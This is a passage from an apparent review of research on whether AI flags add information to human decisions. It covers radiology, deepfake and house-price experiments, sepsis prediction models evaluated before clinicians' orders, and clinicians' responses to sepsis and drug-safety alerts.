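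The explanation is less certain, because the researchers had not registered the model in advance and had to infer what each radiologist saw in an X-ray from the probabilities the radiologist gave. The lack of an average benefit doesn't depend on the model, and neither does the paper's practical conclusion about who should handle each case. Using the observed results directly, the researchers found that the best choice was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom the radiologist with the AI.

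Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists to see who benefited from the AI. On 15 findings instead of two, their agreement with the experts was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate alone gained about 0.7 percentage points more, and those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their actual accuracy gained about 0.5 points more. People who know how often they are wrong would plausibly be better at deciding when to defer. But the result for confidence was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured how well it matched accuracy in two other ways, so it needs repeating with new radiologists.

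### Correlation neglect outside medicine

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation neglect in belief formation*, studied the failure to allow for overlap in a much simpler setting. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated clues that were each right on average. One group saw four independent clues. The other group saw the first clue and three reports, each the average of the first clue and one of the others. Participants knew how the reports were calculated and could recover the original clues with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

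Suppose the first clue is 200 and the other three are 100. The best estimate is the average of the four, 125. Each of the three reports averages the first clue with one of the others, so all three come out at 150. A person who averages the reports with the first clue gets 162.5, which gives that clue 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made this mistake, but people varied a good deal, and some corrected for the overlap. Drawing their attention to the shared clue helped considerably.

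That last finding is encouraging for designers of flags, since a sepsis flag could at least list the readings that triggered it. But many participants still got it wrong even with an exact description of the overlap. A nurse or a security analyst rarely has any such description, and without one they can't calculate how much of the flag is new information.

### When a yes/no recommendation agrees or disagrees

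CheXpert gave the radiologists probabilities, but many flags indicate only that there may be a problem. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested something closer to a flag. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the answer. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases, and their revised answers were in 66%. The AI was right in 76% of cases.

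In 79% of cases people did not change their answer at all. Their response depended mostly on whether the AI agreed with them:

| First answer (chance of being over 21) | AI's recommendation | Average change towards the AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Over 21 | Less than 1 |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | About 8 |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | 20 |
| 10% or less | Over 21 | 29 |

Participants treated the AI's recommendation as redundant when it agreed with a confident first answer, and did much the same when they were less sure. A recommendation of "Over 21" had no detectable effect on average when the first answer was above about 62%. Yet the recommendation did contain new information. Someone who started at 70% and treated the AI's errors as independent of their own should have gone up to about 86%. That is probably too high, because the AI and the participants agreed in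 62.5% of cases, and independent errors would have produced agreement in about 56%. But their agreement was far from complete, and staying at 70% would be right only if the recommendation added nothing.

Correlation neglect would have made participants too confident when the AI's answer matched theirs, but they hardly reacted to agreement and reacted strongly to contradiction. Those who had answered 10% or less moved from an average of 2.5% to 32% after seeing the AI's answer, "Over 21". If they had meant 2.5% literally and known the AI's error rates, they should have moved only to about 7%. Presumably many were less certain than their first answers implied.

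Kovach and colleagues compared several formulas for this behaviour. The type that Agarwal and colleagues used captured only 42% of the predictable variation in people's answers. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep their answer if the recommendation agrees with it and otherwise move part of the way to 50%. The older formula still described about a third of the participants better than a more flexible version of the new rule did. Kovach and colleagues also found some signs of the same pattern in the radiologists' data, with larger changes when a confident AI prediction contradicted a confident radiologist. The estimate that radiologists gave the AI a quarter of its proper weight may therefore be an average of very different reactions to agreement and disagreement.

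The cases where a flag can add most are often those where the overseer believes nothing is wrong, and people do respond in those cases. But a rise from 2.5% to 32% will prompt action only if the overseer's threshold for acting is below 32%. Telling people how accurate the tool is may not help much either, since the half of participants who received the AI's overall accuracy and error rates revised their answers in much the same way as the other half.

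### Measuring the information in a decision

Accuracy doesn't measure how much information a person's decisions contain. Someone who always says 80% when the truth is 60% scores badly, but their answers could be very useful to anyone who knew they exaggerated. Guo and colleagues, whose method stood in for the overseer's knowledge in the theory section, therefore imagine giving each person's decisions to an ideal decision-maker who knows from past cases what such decisions usually mean.

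Suppose people judge 1,000 videos to be "80% likely to be fake", and 600 of them are. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The ideal decision-maker learns from the record that "80%" means 60%, and reports 60% for all 1,000 videos. If the payoff is one minus the squared error, the average payoff is 0.76.
2. The ideal decision-maker now also sees an AI's output. The AI gives a high score to 500 of these videos, of which 450 are fake, and a low score to the other 500, of which 150 are fake.
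3. The best reports are now 90% for the first 500 and 30% for the rest, and the average payoff rises to 0.85.
4. The AI has added 0.09 to what people's own judgements contained.

Averaged over all cases, this gain is what Guo and colleagues call the agent-complementary information value:

$$\text{ACIV}(V;D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

D is the set of recorded decisions, V is the extra signal, and R is the ideal decision-maker's average payoff. This measure is v(A|H) with people's decisions used in place of everything they know. With real data, the probabilities in steps 1 and 3 come from fitted statistical models, so a poorly calibrated model will give the wrong value.

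The method can also measure how much of a tool's information people's final decisions reflect. Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (fakes made with AI), saw an AI's prediction and could then change their minds. On a scale from what an ideal decision-maker could achieve with no information (0%) to what they could achieve with everything on record (100%), people's first judgements contained about 15% of the available value and the AI's predictions about 65%. People's final judgements contained only about 30%.

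More than half of the AI's information was missing from these people's answers. Consistent exaggeration or caution can't explain the loss, because the ideal decision-maker corrects for both. Guo and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI without thinking about what its prediction was based on, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people who copied the AI would have passed on its full 65%. It seems more likely that some people followed the AI while others didn't, or that the same people followed it only in some cases, with little regard to when it was right.

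The 100% mark covers only the judgements, the AI's predictions and seven features of the videos that researchers had labelled by hand, such as whether a face flickered. A video contains much more than that, so all three percentages would be lower on a scale that included everything a viewer could see.

Guo and colleagues found the same gap between available and realised value in data on four other tasks, including spotting sarcasm and classifying art. The AI's advice reduced people's squared error in all four, but the reduction was at most about 37% of the value the advice could have added to their first answers.

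They also looked at radiologists' ordinary written reports from a Boston hospital, using blood tests for heart trouble as the right answer. Each of five AI models contained at least 20% of the available information that the reports had not used, and the reports also added something to every model. Blood tests have the advantage of being independent of radiologists' judgement, unlike the right answers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which came from other radiologists. But the analysis reduced each report to labels of positive, negative or uncertain, which discarded any finer judgement in the text. The AI models may therefore look more useful than they would have been to the radiologists who wrote the reports.

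### Showing people what they lack

If people waste information because they can't tell which part of it is new, it might help to point that part out. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who each guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and given meaningless scales. One AI used all six facts, so its predictions included information that people could not work out themselves. The other used only the four facts that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. The first AI's predictions could still add more than twice as much to people's own guesses.

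Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw how many dollars each fact added to or subtracted from it. A third group saw the dollar amounts too, with highlights on the facts that supplied information people's guesses usually lacked. The table shows how much each AI reduced people's average error, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI with six facts | AI with four facts |
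|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and dollar amounts | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, dollar amounts and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Without highlights, the AI that had more to add was no more helpful than the other. Across all three groups, its advantage was 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant. So a high marginal value alone did not lead to better decisions, as the theory in the previous section allows. With highlights, people made more use of the AI that had more to add. But they gained less from the other AI than people without highlights did, perhaps because the highlights drew attention to facts they had already taken into account.

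The effect of the highlights is small, about one percentage point of the house price. The significance tests also treat each person's 12 guesses as independent observations, which makes the result seem more certain than it is. The researchers knew what people were missing because they had hidden the meaning of two facts. A hospital would first have to find out what its nurses tend to miss, using a record of judgements they made without the tool.

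### Conditions the experiments leave out

People in these experiments dealt with one case at a time and saw the tool's output for every case they judged with its help. A nurse with several patients may read a flag an hour late or not at all. The experiments measure what happens after a person has paid attention, so they can't show whether a flag is useful because it directs attention to a case nobody was looking at. This probably matters most in security and in monitoring AI agents, where people see only a small fraction of the cases.

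The problems were also common in these experiments. Half of the photographs showed people over 21, and about half of the videos were fake, whereas successful attacks were far rarer among the alerts at the Illinois security centre. People who almost never see a real problem may come to dismiss flags, and an experiment with a 50% base rate would not reveal this.

The stakes were also low, because the radiologists were reading old cases and their decisions could not affect patients. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference, but a bonus is a poor substitute for the fear of missing a patient's illness.

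Experience of when the tool is right may be the most important omission. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and people in the photograph experiment worked through 160 cases without changing how they responded to the AI. Neither paper mentions telling people after each case whether the AI had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it. This kind of learning can make a difference. Investors in an experiment by Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023) ignored the correlation between two assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but took it into account after drawing a series of outcomes themselves.

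*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a radiologist who accepts a flag may have already seen the clot, found it only because of the flag, or trusted the AI without checking.

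## Hospital records before and after clinicians act

Hospital records seldom contain a doctor's suspicions, but they show to the minute when the doctor ordered a test or a drug. Researchers can use such an order as a recognition proxy, a recorded act that suggests someone already suspected the problem. They then evaluate a prediction model using only the scores it produced before that act. The model should keep most of its accuracy if it picks out sick patients before doctors do, but lose most of it if its scores mostly rise after doctors have started ordering tests. The method needs no experiment or survey, so researchers can apply it to tens of thousands of past patients.

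### Sepsis scores at Michigan

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to evaluate sepsis predictions in this way. It examined the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital set it to send an alert when the score reached 6. The researchers collected the scores from 77,582 hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020. In 3,766 of these stays (4.9%), the patient met at least one of two official American definitions of sepsis.

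The four proxies were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test that tries to grow bacteria from the blood) and a lactate measurement (lactate builds up when tissues are short of oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

An alert fires the first time a score crosses the threshold, so Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time. They repeated the calculation with three cut-offs.

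| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only one in five sepsis patients reached the alert threshold before a clinician had done anything about the sepsis. The top row's figure of four in five includes scores from patients who had been on treatment for days, so a hospital that saw only that row would overestimate the model. The positive predictive value in the bottom row is almost the same as the base rate, so a flag at that stage carried practically no information about who would develop sepsis.

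The result depends on the choice of proxy. The AUROC was 0.53 with blood cultures as the only proxy and 0.61 with only fluids, which is hardly lower than with no proxy. Fluids made little difference because doctors ordered them in fewer than a third of the sepsis stays, typically a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues think blood cultures made the most difference because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis.

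### How a model picks up clinicians' suspicion

Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, meaning that information about the right answer has got into a model's inputs. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* covers a blatant form of it. Some researchers predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes, including one for brain death, that staff finalise only after the patient has left.

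Leakage through orders is harder to spot, because the orders are already in the record when the model makes its prediction. The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so a model trained on past records will raise their scores. This makes the model more accurate, but the doctor who prescribed the antibiotics learns nothing from the higher score.

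Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, distinguish data that exist because a clinician made a decision, such as an unusual request for a blood test, from data that describe the patient's body, such as the test result. The request can be more informative than the result. They cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test taken at an unusual hour had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

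Researchers used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals to see how much a model could predict from clinicians' actions. A bill lists the tests, drugs and procedures a patient received, but not the test results. They trained models on the first day's charges, the patient's demographic details and the information available on admission. They then compared these models with the best published ones, which used complete medical records from two hospitals.

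| Outcome | AUROC from first-day bills | AUROC from complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models came close with very little data. *Behind the paper*, a short account of the same research, reports an average of 120 items per patient, compared with 217,000 for the complete records.

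Clinicians' suspicions don't explain all of that accuracy, since models that had only the demographic and admission details achieved much of it. The models with complete records also may not have relied on orders. They could have made similar predictions from blood pressure and laboratory results, because sick patients have both worse results and longer bills. Even so, the comparison shows that a high AUROC is poor evidence that a model adds to what doctors already know. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a model should have to outperform the billing models before anyone claims that it can guide clinicians, which seems a reasonable minimum.

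When tested only on heart-attack patients, a billing model trained on all admissions did markedly worse than one trained only on heart attacks. One explanation is that the general model relied partly on inferring the doctors' diagnoses from their orders, which doesn't help when every patient has the same diagnosis.

Test orders can also mislead a model. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test for it and drops the suspicion when the result is normal. A model that has learned to associate the order with bad outcomes may still rate the patient as high risk. The doctor might then start looking for a problem, although the rating is based only on the suspicion the doctor has just dropped.

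Some models have inputs designed to record what clinicians chose to measure. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) gave their models an extra input for each measurement to indicate whether it was missing. They acknowledge that such inputs may reflect a particular hospital's testing habits. Their main model's AUROC fell from 0.84 on American intensive-care patients to 0.67 on patients in Berlin. Testing habits may well differ between the two settings, but so did the patients and the way the researchers identified infections.

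Clinicians' decisions can be part of the outcome a model learns to predict, as well as part of its inputs. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition that many developers use, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually identify a suspected infection by looking for a culture and antibiotics close together in time. A model trained on this definition therefore learns, in part, to predict when clinicians will treat.

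A sepsis model may also learn to predict an onset time that falls after clinicians would have begun treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that warned three hours before onset would therefore warn four hours after the average time at which these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

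Seven hours is probably an overestimate for ordinary practice, because a clinician reading a case description in a survey has been prompted to look for trouble and has no other patients to see. At Michigan, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. But a quarter of orders came more than 11 hours before, so for many patients a model that predicts the official onset is predicting an event that happens well after clinicians have ordered antibiotics.

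### What an order shows about suspicion

A lactate order was the earliest proxy in 47.1% of the Michigan sepsis stays. But 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets, which are standard bundles of tests and treatments that a doctor can request together. American hospitals also have an incentive to act early, because a national quality measure assesses how promptly they treat sepsis. Some doctors must therefore have ordered lactate out of routine or caution, without particularly suspecting sepsis. In those cases, the cut-off comes too early and excludes predictions that would have given the doctor new information, so the model looks worse than it is.

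The opposite error makes a model look better. If a doctor suspects sepsis but waits before ordering anything, the record doesn't show the suspicion, so the model's scores during the wait count as coming before recognition. The same happens when a nurse has noticed that a patient looks grey and is trying to reach a doctor.

A flag that comes after a proxy can still be useful, because a doctor who has ordered a blood culture may still be holding off on antibiotics. For a tool meant to speed up treatment, the first order for antibiotics or fluids is a fairer cut-off than the first test. Kamran and colleagues also calculated the AUROC this way and got 0.55, which is better than 0.47 but still close to guessing. The model's poor result therefore does not depend on counting every test as a sign of suspicion.

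Even with a perfect proxy, this method measures stand-alone accuracy over an earlier stretch of the patient's stay, not marginal value, v(A|H). A model could do well by recognising patients whom any doctor would have recognised a few minutes later.

The patients whom doctors treat early may also differ from the ones they miss. In 573 (15%) of the Michigan sepsis stays, the patient met the criteria before any of the four orders, and in 228 of those no such order ever came. A flag could have mattered most in these 573 stays, but a single AUROC mostly reflects the other 85%, so it can't show whether the model was good at finding the patients whom doctors were slow to treat.

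*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* comes closer to testing whether a tool can find what people overlook. The researchers divided the sepsis patients according to whether staff had ordered a sepsis screen or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage, the initial assessment on arrival. They then checked how well their models did on the patients for whom staff had ordered neither. Half an hour is a short time, though, so staff may not have overlooked all of these cases.

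### Unequal time to reach a high score

Differences in record length may explain part of the Michigan result. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. With a score every 20 minutes, a typical sepsis patient has about 15 chances to reach the alert threshold and a typical patient without sepsis has 258. If each score had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, about 1.5% of the shorter records and 23% of the longer ones would contain a false alert. Successive scores for the same patient are far from independent, so the real difference would be smaller but in the same direction.

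The published figures suggest that this happened. Calculations from the sensitivities and positive predictive values show that about a fifth of the patients without sepsis reached the threshold whichever cut-off the researchers used. The proportion of sepsis patients who reached it fell from 79% to 38% and then to 20%. This would be expected if each successive cut-off shortened only the sepsis patients' records. It would also explain how the AUROC could drop below 0.5, which is hard to explain if the model was merely uninformative.

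Do and colleagues measured the size of this bias in intensive-care patients. They paired each patient without sepsis with a sepsis patient and ended both records after the same number of hours. Matching the records this way raised the AUROC by 0.04 in the American data and by 0.08 in Berlin when they used the highest score in each stay, as Kamran and colleagues had. Adding 0.08 to the Michigan figure would give 0.55, still a poor result. But the correction at Michigan might well be larger, since the typical patient without sepsis in the Berlin data spent only one day in intensive care.

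Kamran and colleagues knew that an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first proxy and 79 on meeting the criteria. They therefore divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

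So the fall was not confined to patients the hospital knew very little about. The analysis does not account for the unequal length of the records, because the researchers compared each group with all the patients without sepsis. Even within a group, the later cut-off always gave the sepsis patients more time to reach a high score.

For their other, more informative check, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders.

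| Scores included | Epic model (AUROC) | Model without orders (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fall | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The simple model had no access to clinicians' orders, so its fall of 0.09 must have some other cause, such as shorter records or milder symptoms early on. If that cause affected both models equally, it accounts for about three-fifths of the Epic model's fall, and the Epic model's reliance on orders accounts for the rest. This split is rough because nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's suspicion, and shorter records may not harm both models equally.

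The evidence that the Epic model depended on orders is therefore moderate, and much weaker than the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 makes it seem. Whether the model was useful is a separate question. Even if it did badly before treatment only because it had too little data, its flags would still have come too late to prompt the doctors. Unequal records are a more serious objection, because they can make a useful model look useless.

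### The revised Epic model

In 2022 Epic released a new version of the model. It uses a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Its inputs still include medications and procedures. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the updated model at four American health systems, including the University of Michigan. The data covered 227,091 hospital visits, and 7,401 of the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. The researchers used the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis.

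| Health system | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The new model lost almost none of its accuracy when the researchers excluded scores that came after the first order. It also did better than the old version on the same patients at all four health systems. These results are the best evidence so far that a widely used sepsis model can distinguish patients by sepsis risk before clinicians act.

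The warning times are less impressive than they look because they include only the sepsis patients whom the model flagged correctly, and they start from the first time the score crossed the threshold. In Oregon, a quarter of the warnings came more than 42 hours before the first order, and some of those early high scores may have been unrelated to the later infection. Most flags were also wrong. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases before onset, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. At Michigan, where the warnings came earliest, only about one in eight flagged patients developed sepsis, so a doctor who waited after a flag would usually have been right.

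Some of the improvement since the earlier Michigan study probably comes from a change in the patients. Kamran and colleagues included only people admitted to hospital. Wong and colleagues also included people whom the emergency department sent home, and at Emory and MetroHealth the typical patient without sepsis left within about five hours. Including these patients makes the records more equal in length, which is fairer to the model, but it also makes the task easier, because someone with a sprained ankle is easy to distinguish from someone with sepsis. The old model benefited too. Its AUROC before onset was between 0.65 and 0.84 in the new data, compared with 0.62 in the earlier study.

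Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give an idea of how much the mix of patients affects a model's AUROC. They ran the new model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across 198,494 visits, but in 68% of those visits the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, even before the researchers excluded any scores for coming too late.

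They then applied Kamran and colleagues' method and concluded that the model's performance did not fall significantly. For Sepsis-3 this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because they dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so a cut-off at the culture or antibiotic order removes few of the scores they had originally counted. The American quality-measure definition is a better test because it dates onset from the patient's symptoms and organ function. With that definition the AUROC fell only slightly from 0.94, which supports the new model.

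With lactate as the proxy, however, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This may partly reflect another change in the patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That area usually rises when a larger share of the patients have the condition, so the lactate cut-off probably left a sicker group in which sepsis was harder to pick out. Doctors are also most likely to want help with these patients.

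Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of unequal records. They ran the new model silently on 31,951 hospital visits in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The usual method, which uses one high score per visit, gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours, using each patient's highest score from the past two hours to predict sepsis in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62 over the hours, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

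Other hospitals have had better results when scoring individual predictions. Wong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Tufts used the general version of the model without training it on local patients, which may explain part of the difference. The hour-by-hour comparison is also more demanding. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model that gave everyone higher scores early in their stay would look more accurate when all hours were pooled, but not when patients were compared hour by hour. None of the three evaluations of the new model combines an hour-by-hour comparison with a cut-off at the first order, so it is unclear how well the model distinguishes between untreated patients at the same point in their stay.

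At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, clinicians could see the new model's alerts. An alert may therefore have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could have made the patient count as a sepsis case the model had predicted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new model arrived, so this probably did not happen often. The silent evaluations at Mass General Brigham and Tufts do not have this problem.

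All three evaluations rely on Sepsis-3 for their main results, and Wong and colleagues point out that it captures only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it. A flag on that patient would have been a unique catch (a real problem that no person had noticed or would have noticed in time), but the evaluation would record it as a false alarm.

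## What clinicians and security analysts say about the flags they receive

Asking recipients whether a flag was news to them is more direct than searching hospital records for orders. Some software also prompts people for a reason when they dismiss a flag, and researchers can read those reasons later.

### Nurses and doctors on the same sepsis tool

For *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia for six weeks in late 2016. The hospital had introduced a sepsis alert called Early Warning System 2.0 five months earlier. The alert fired 362 times during those six weeks, always for patients outside intensive care. The researchers questioned nurses and "providers", an American term for doctors and others who can prescribe, within six hours of each alert and again after 48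 hours. In the first survey, 180 nurses and 107 providers responded, but only 43 nurses and 44 providers responded to the second.

| Answer within six hours of the flag | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time of the flag | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new about the patient after responding to the flag | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
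| Said the flag changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the flag helpful | 42% | 16% |

The tool seems to have given nurses more new information than it gave providers. Two in five providers thought the patient had sepsis when the flag arrived, compared with about one in eight nurses. A nurse could therefore learn from a flag what the doctor already suspected but perhaps had not yet mentioned. An evaluation that asked only doctors would have missed most of the benefit that staff reported.

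The 62% of providers whose view did not change could include some who disbelieved the flag as well as some who already suspected sepsis, so 62% is not the share of flags that were redundant. Based on the percentages alone, between 2% and 40% of providers already thought the patient had sepsis and kept the same view. Among nurses, that share is at most 13%. At least 42% of nurses neither thought the patient had sepsis nor changed their view of the risk, which suggests they thought the flag was wrong.

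More nurses said the flag changed the patient's care (30%) than found anything new about the patient (24%), so some acted differently without new information. They may have checked the patient more often or used the flag as a reason to call a doctor.

The low response rates make all these figures uncertain. The true share of flags for which providers thought the patient had sepsis could be anywhere from 12%, if none of those who ignored the survey thought so, to 82%, if all of them did. Many of the nurses' and providers' answers are also about different patients, since at least 73 nurses answered about a flag for which no provider did. The gap between 13% and 40% is probably too large to be explained by this alone, but its exact size is unreliable.

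Later interviews in the same city suggest why experienced staff found such flags less useful. For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, which had used two versions of a sepsis early warning system. One nurse recalled that an older alert helped to spot trends too slight for nurses to notice. Another complained about alerts for small changes in heart rate, when the patient might just be getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. A clinician who had followed a patient for days and was confident in the treatment plan would dismiss the sepsis pop-up "just to get it off the screen". The interviewees expected flags to be more useful to novices and to staff who had just rotated onto a ward, which makes sense because they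 know less about the patients.

### Reasons for overriding drug-safety flags

A drug-safety flag appears when someone prescribes a drug that may interact with another, duplicates an existing prescription, or may cause an allergic reaction. The prescriber can cancel the order or override the flag. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that prescribers override about 80% of interaction flags. Many systems prompt for a reason when a prescriber overrides a flag, so the logs should show how often prescribers already knew about the risk.

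Even in the largest recent log, it is hard to tell how often clinicians already knew about the problem flagged. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. The menu option closest to "I already knew", "Physician Previously Reviewed", accounted for 0.8% of them. Adding "Physician Addressed" and "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" brings the share to 11.5%, but a physician could have done that reviewing after seeing the flag.

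Even the higher figure could be far too low. In 43% of cases the logged reason was "Physician Approved Override", which doesn't explain the decision, and in another 38% the prescriber chose no reason. Prescribers typed their own explanation for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. They sampled most types of flag in similar numbers, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of the total. Weighting their verdicts by how often prescribers overrode each type raises the share judged appropriate to about 87%. The pharmacists reported their verdicts by type of flag rather than by logged reason, so it is unclear whether the physicians who said they had already reviewed the problem were right to override.

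An older study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), did check individual override reasons against patients' charts. It sampled 496 overridden interaction flags from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode flags most often. The results may therefore look worse than ordinary practice.

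| Logged reason | Share of overrides | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 43.9% (218) | 121 were appropriate, and the prescriber ordered the test in time in 43 of those |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 15.7% (78) | The newer drug had run for five half-lives in 63 cases |

Prescribers who gave "already tolerated" as their reason were claiming prior knowledge. Five half-lives is roughly the time a drug takes to reach a steady level in the body, so the charts were compatible with most of these claims. But the charts don't show that the prescriber had thought about the combination before the flag appeared, and the paper's abstract is more critical, stating that no evidence confirmed the claims. All 78 of these overrides appear to have counted as appropriate in the initial screening, apparently because the reviewers sent any override with this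 reason on to the chart review. That judgment may therefore have depended on the prescriber's own claim.

"Will monitor" is harder to interpret because it is a promise about the future. A doctor who had already arranged a blood test would choose it, and so would one who had just learned of the interaction from the flag, although the flag was useful only to the second. In about two-thirds of the appropriate cases, the prescriber did not order the test within the time the reviewers allowed. Some of those prescribers may have forgotten, but others probably chose whichever reason let them continue with the prescription.

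More recent logs also leave it unclear whether prescribers knew about the problem before the alert appeared. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital, 33.0% of the reasons were "will monitor" and 25.7% were that the patient had already tolerated the combination. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that prescribers overrode 98.9% of about 101,000 allergy flags, most often with the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%).

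The recorded share of prescribers who "already knew" ranges from under 1% in Riyadh to about 26% in the single-hospital study. Much of that difference probably comes from the wording of the menus.

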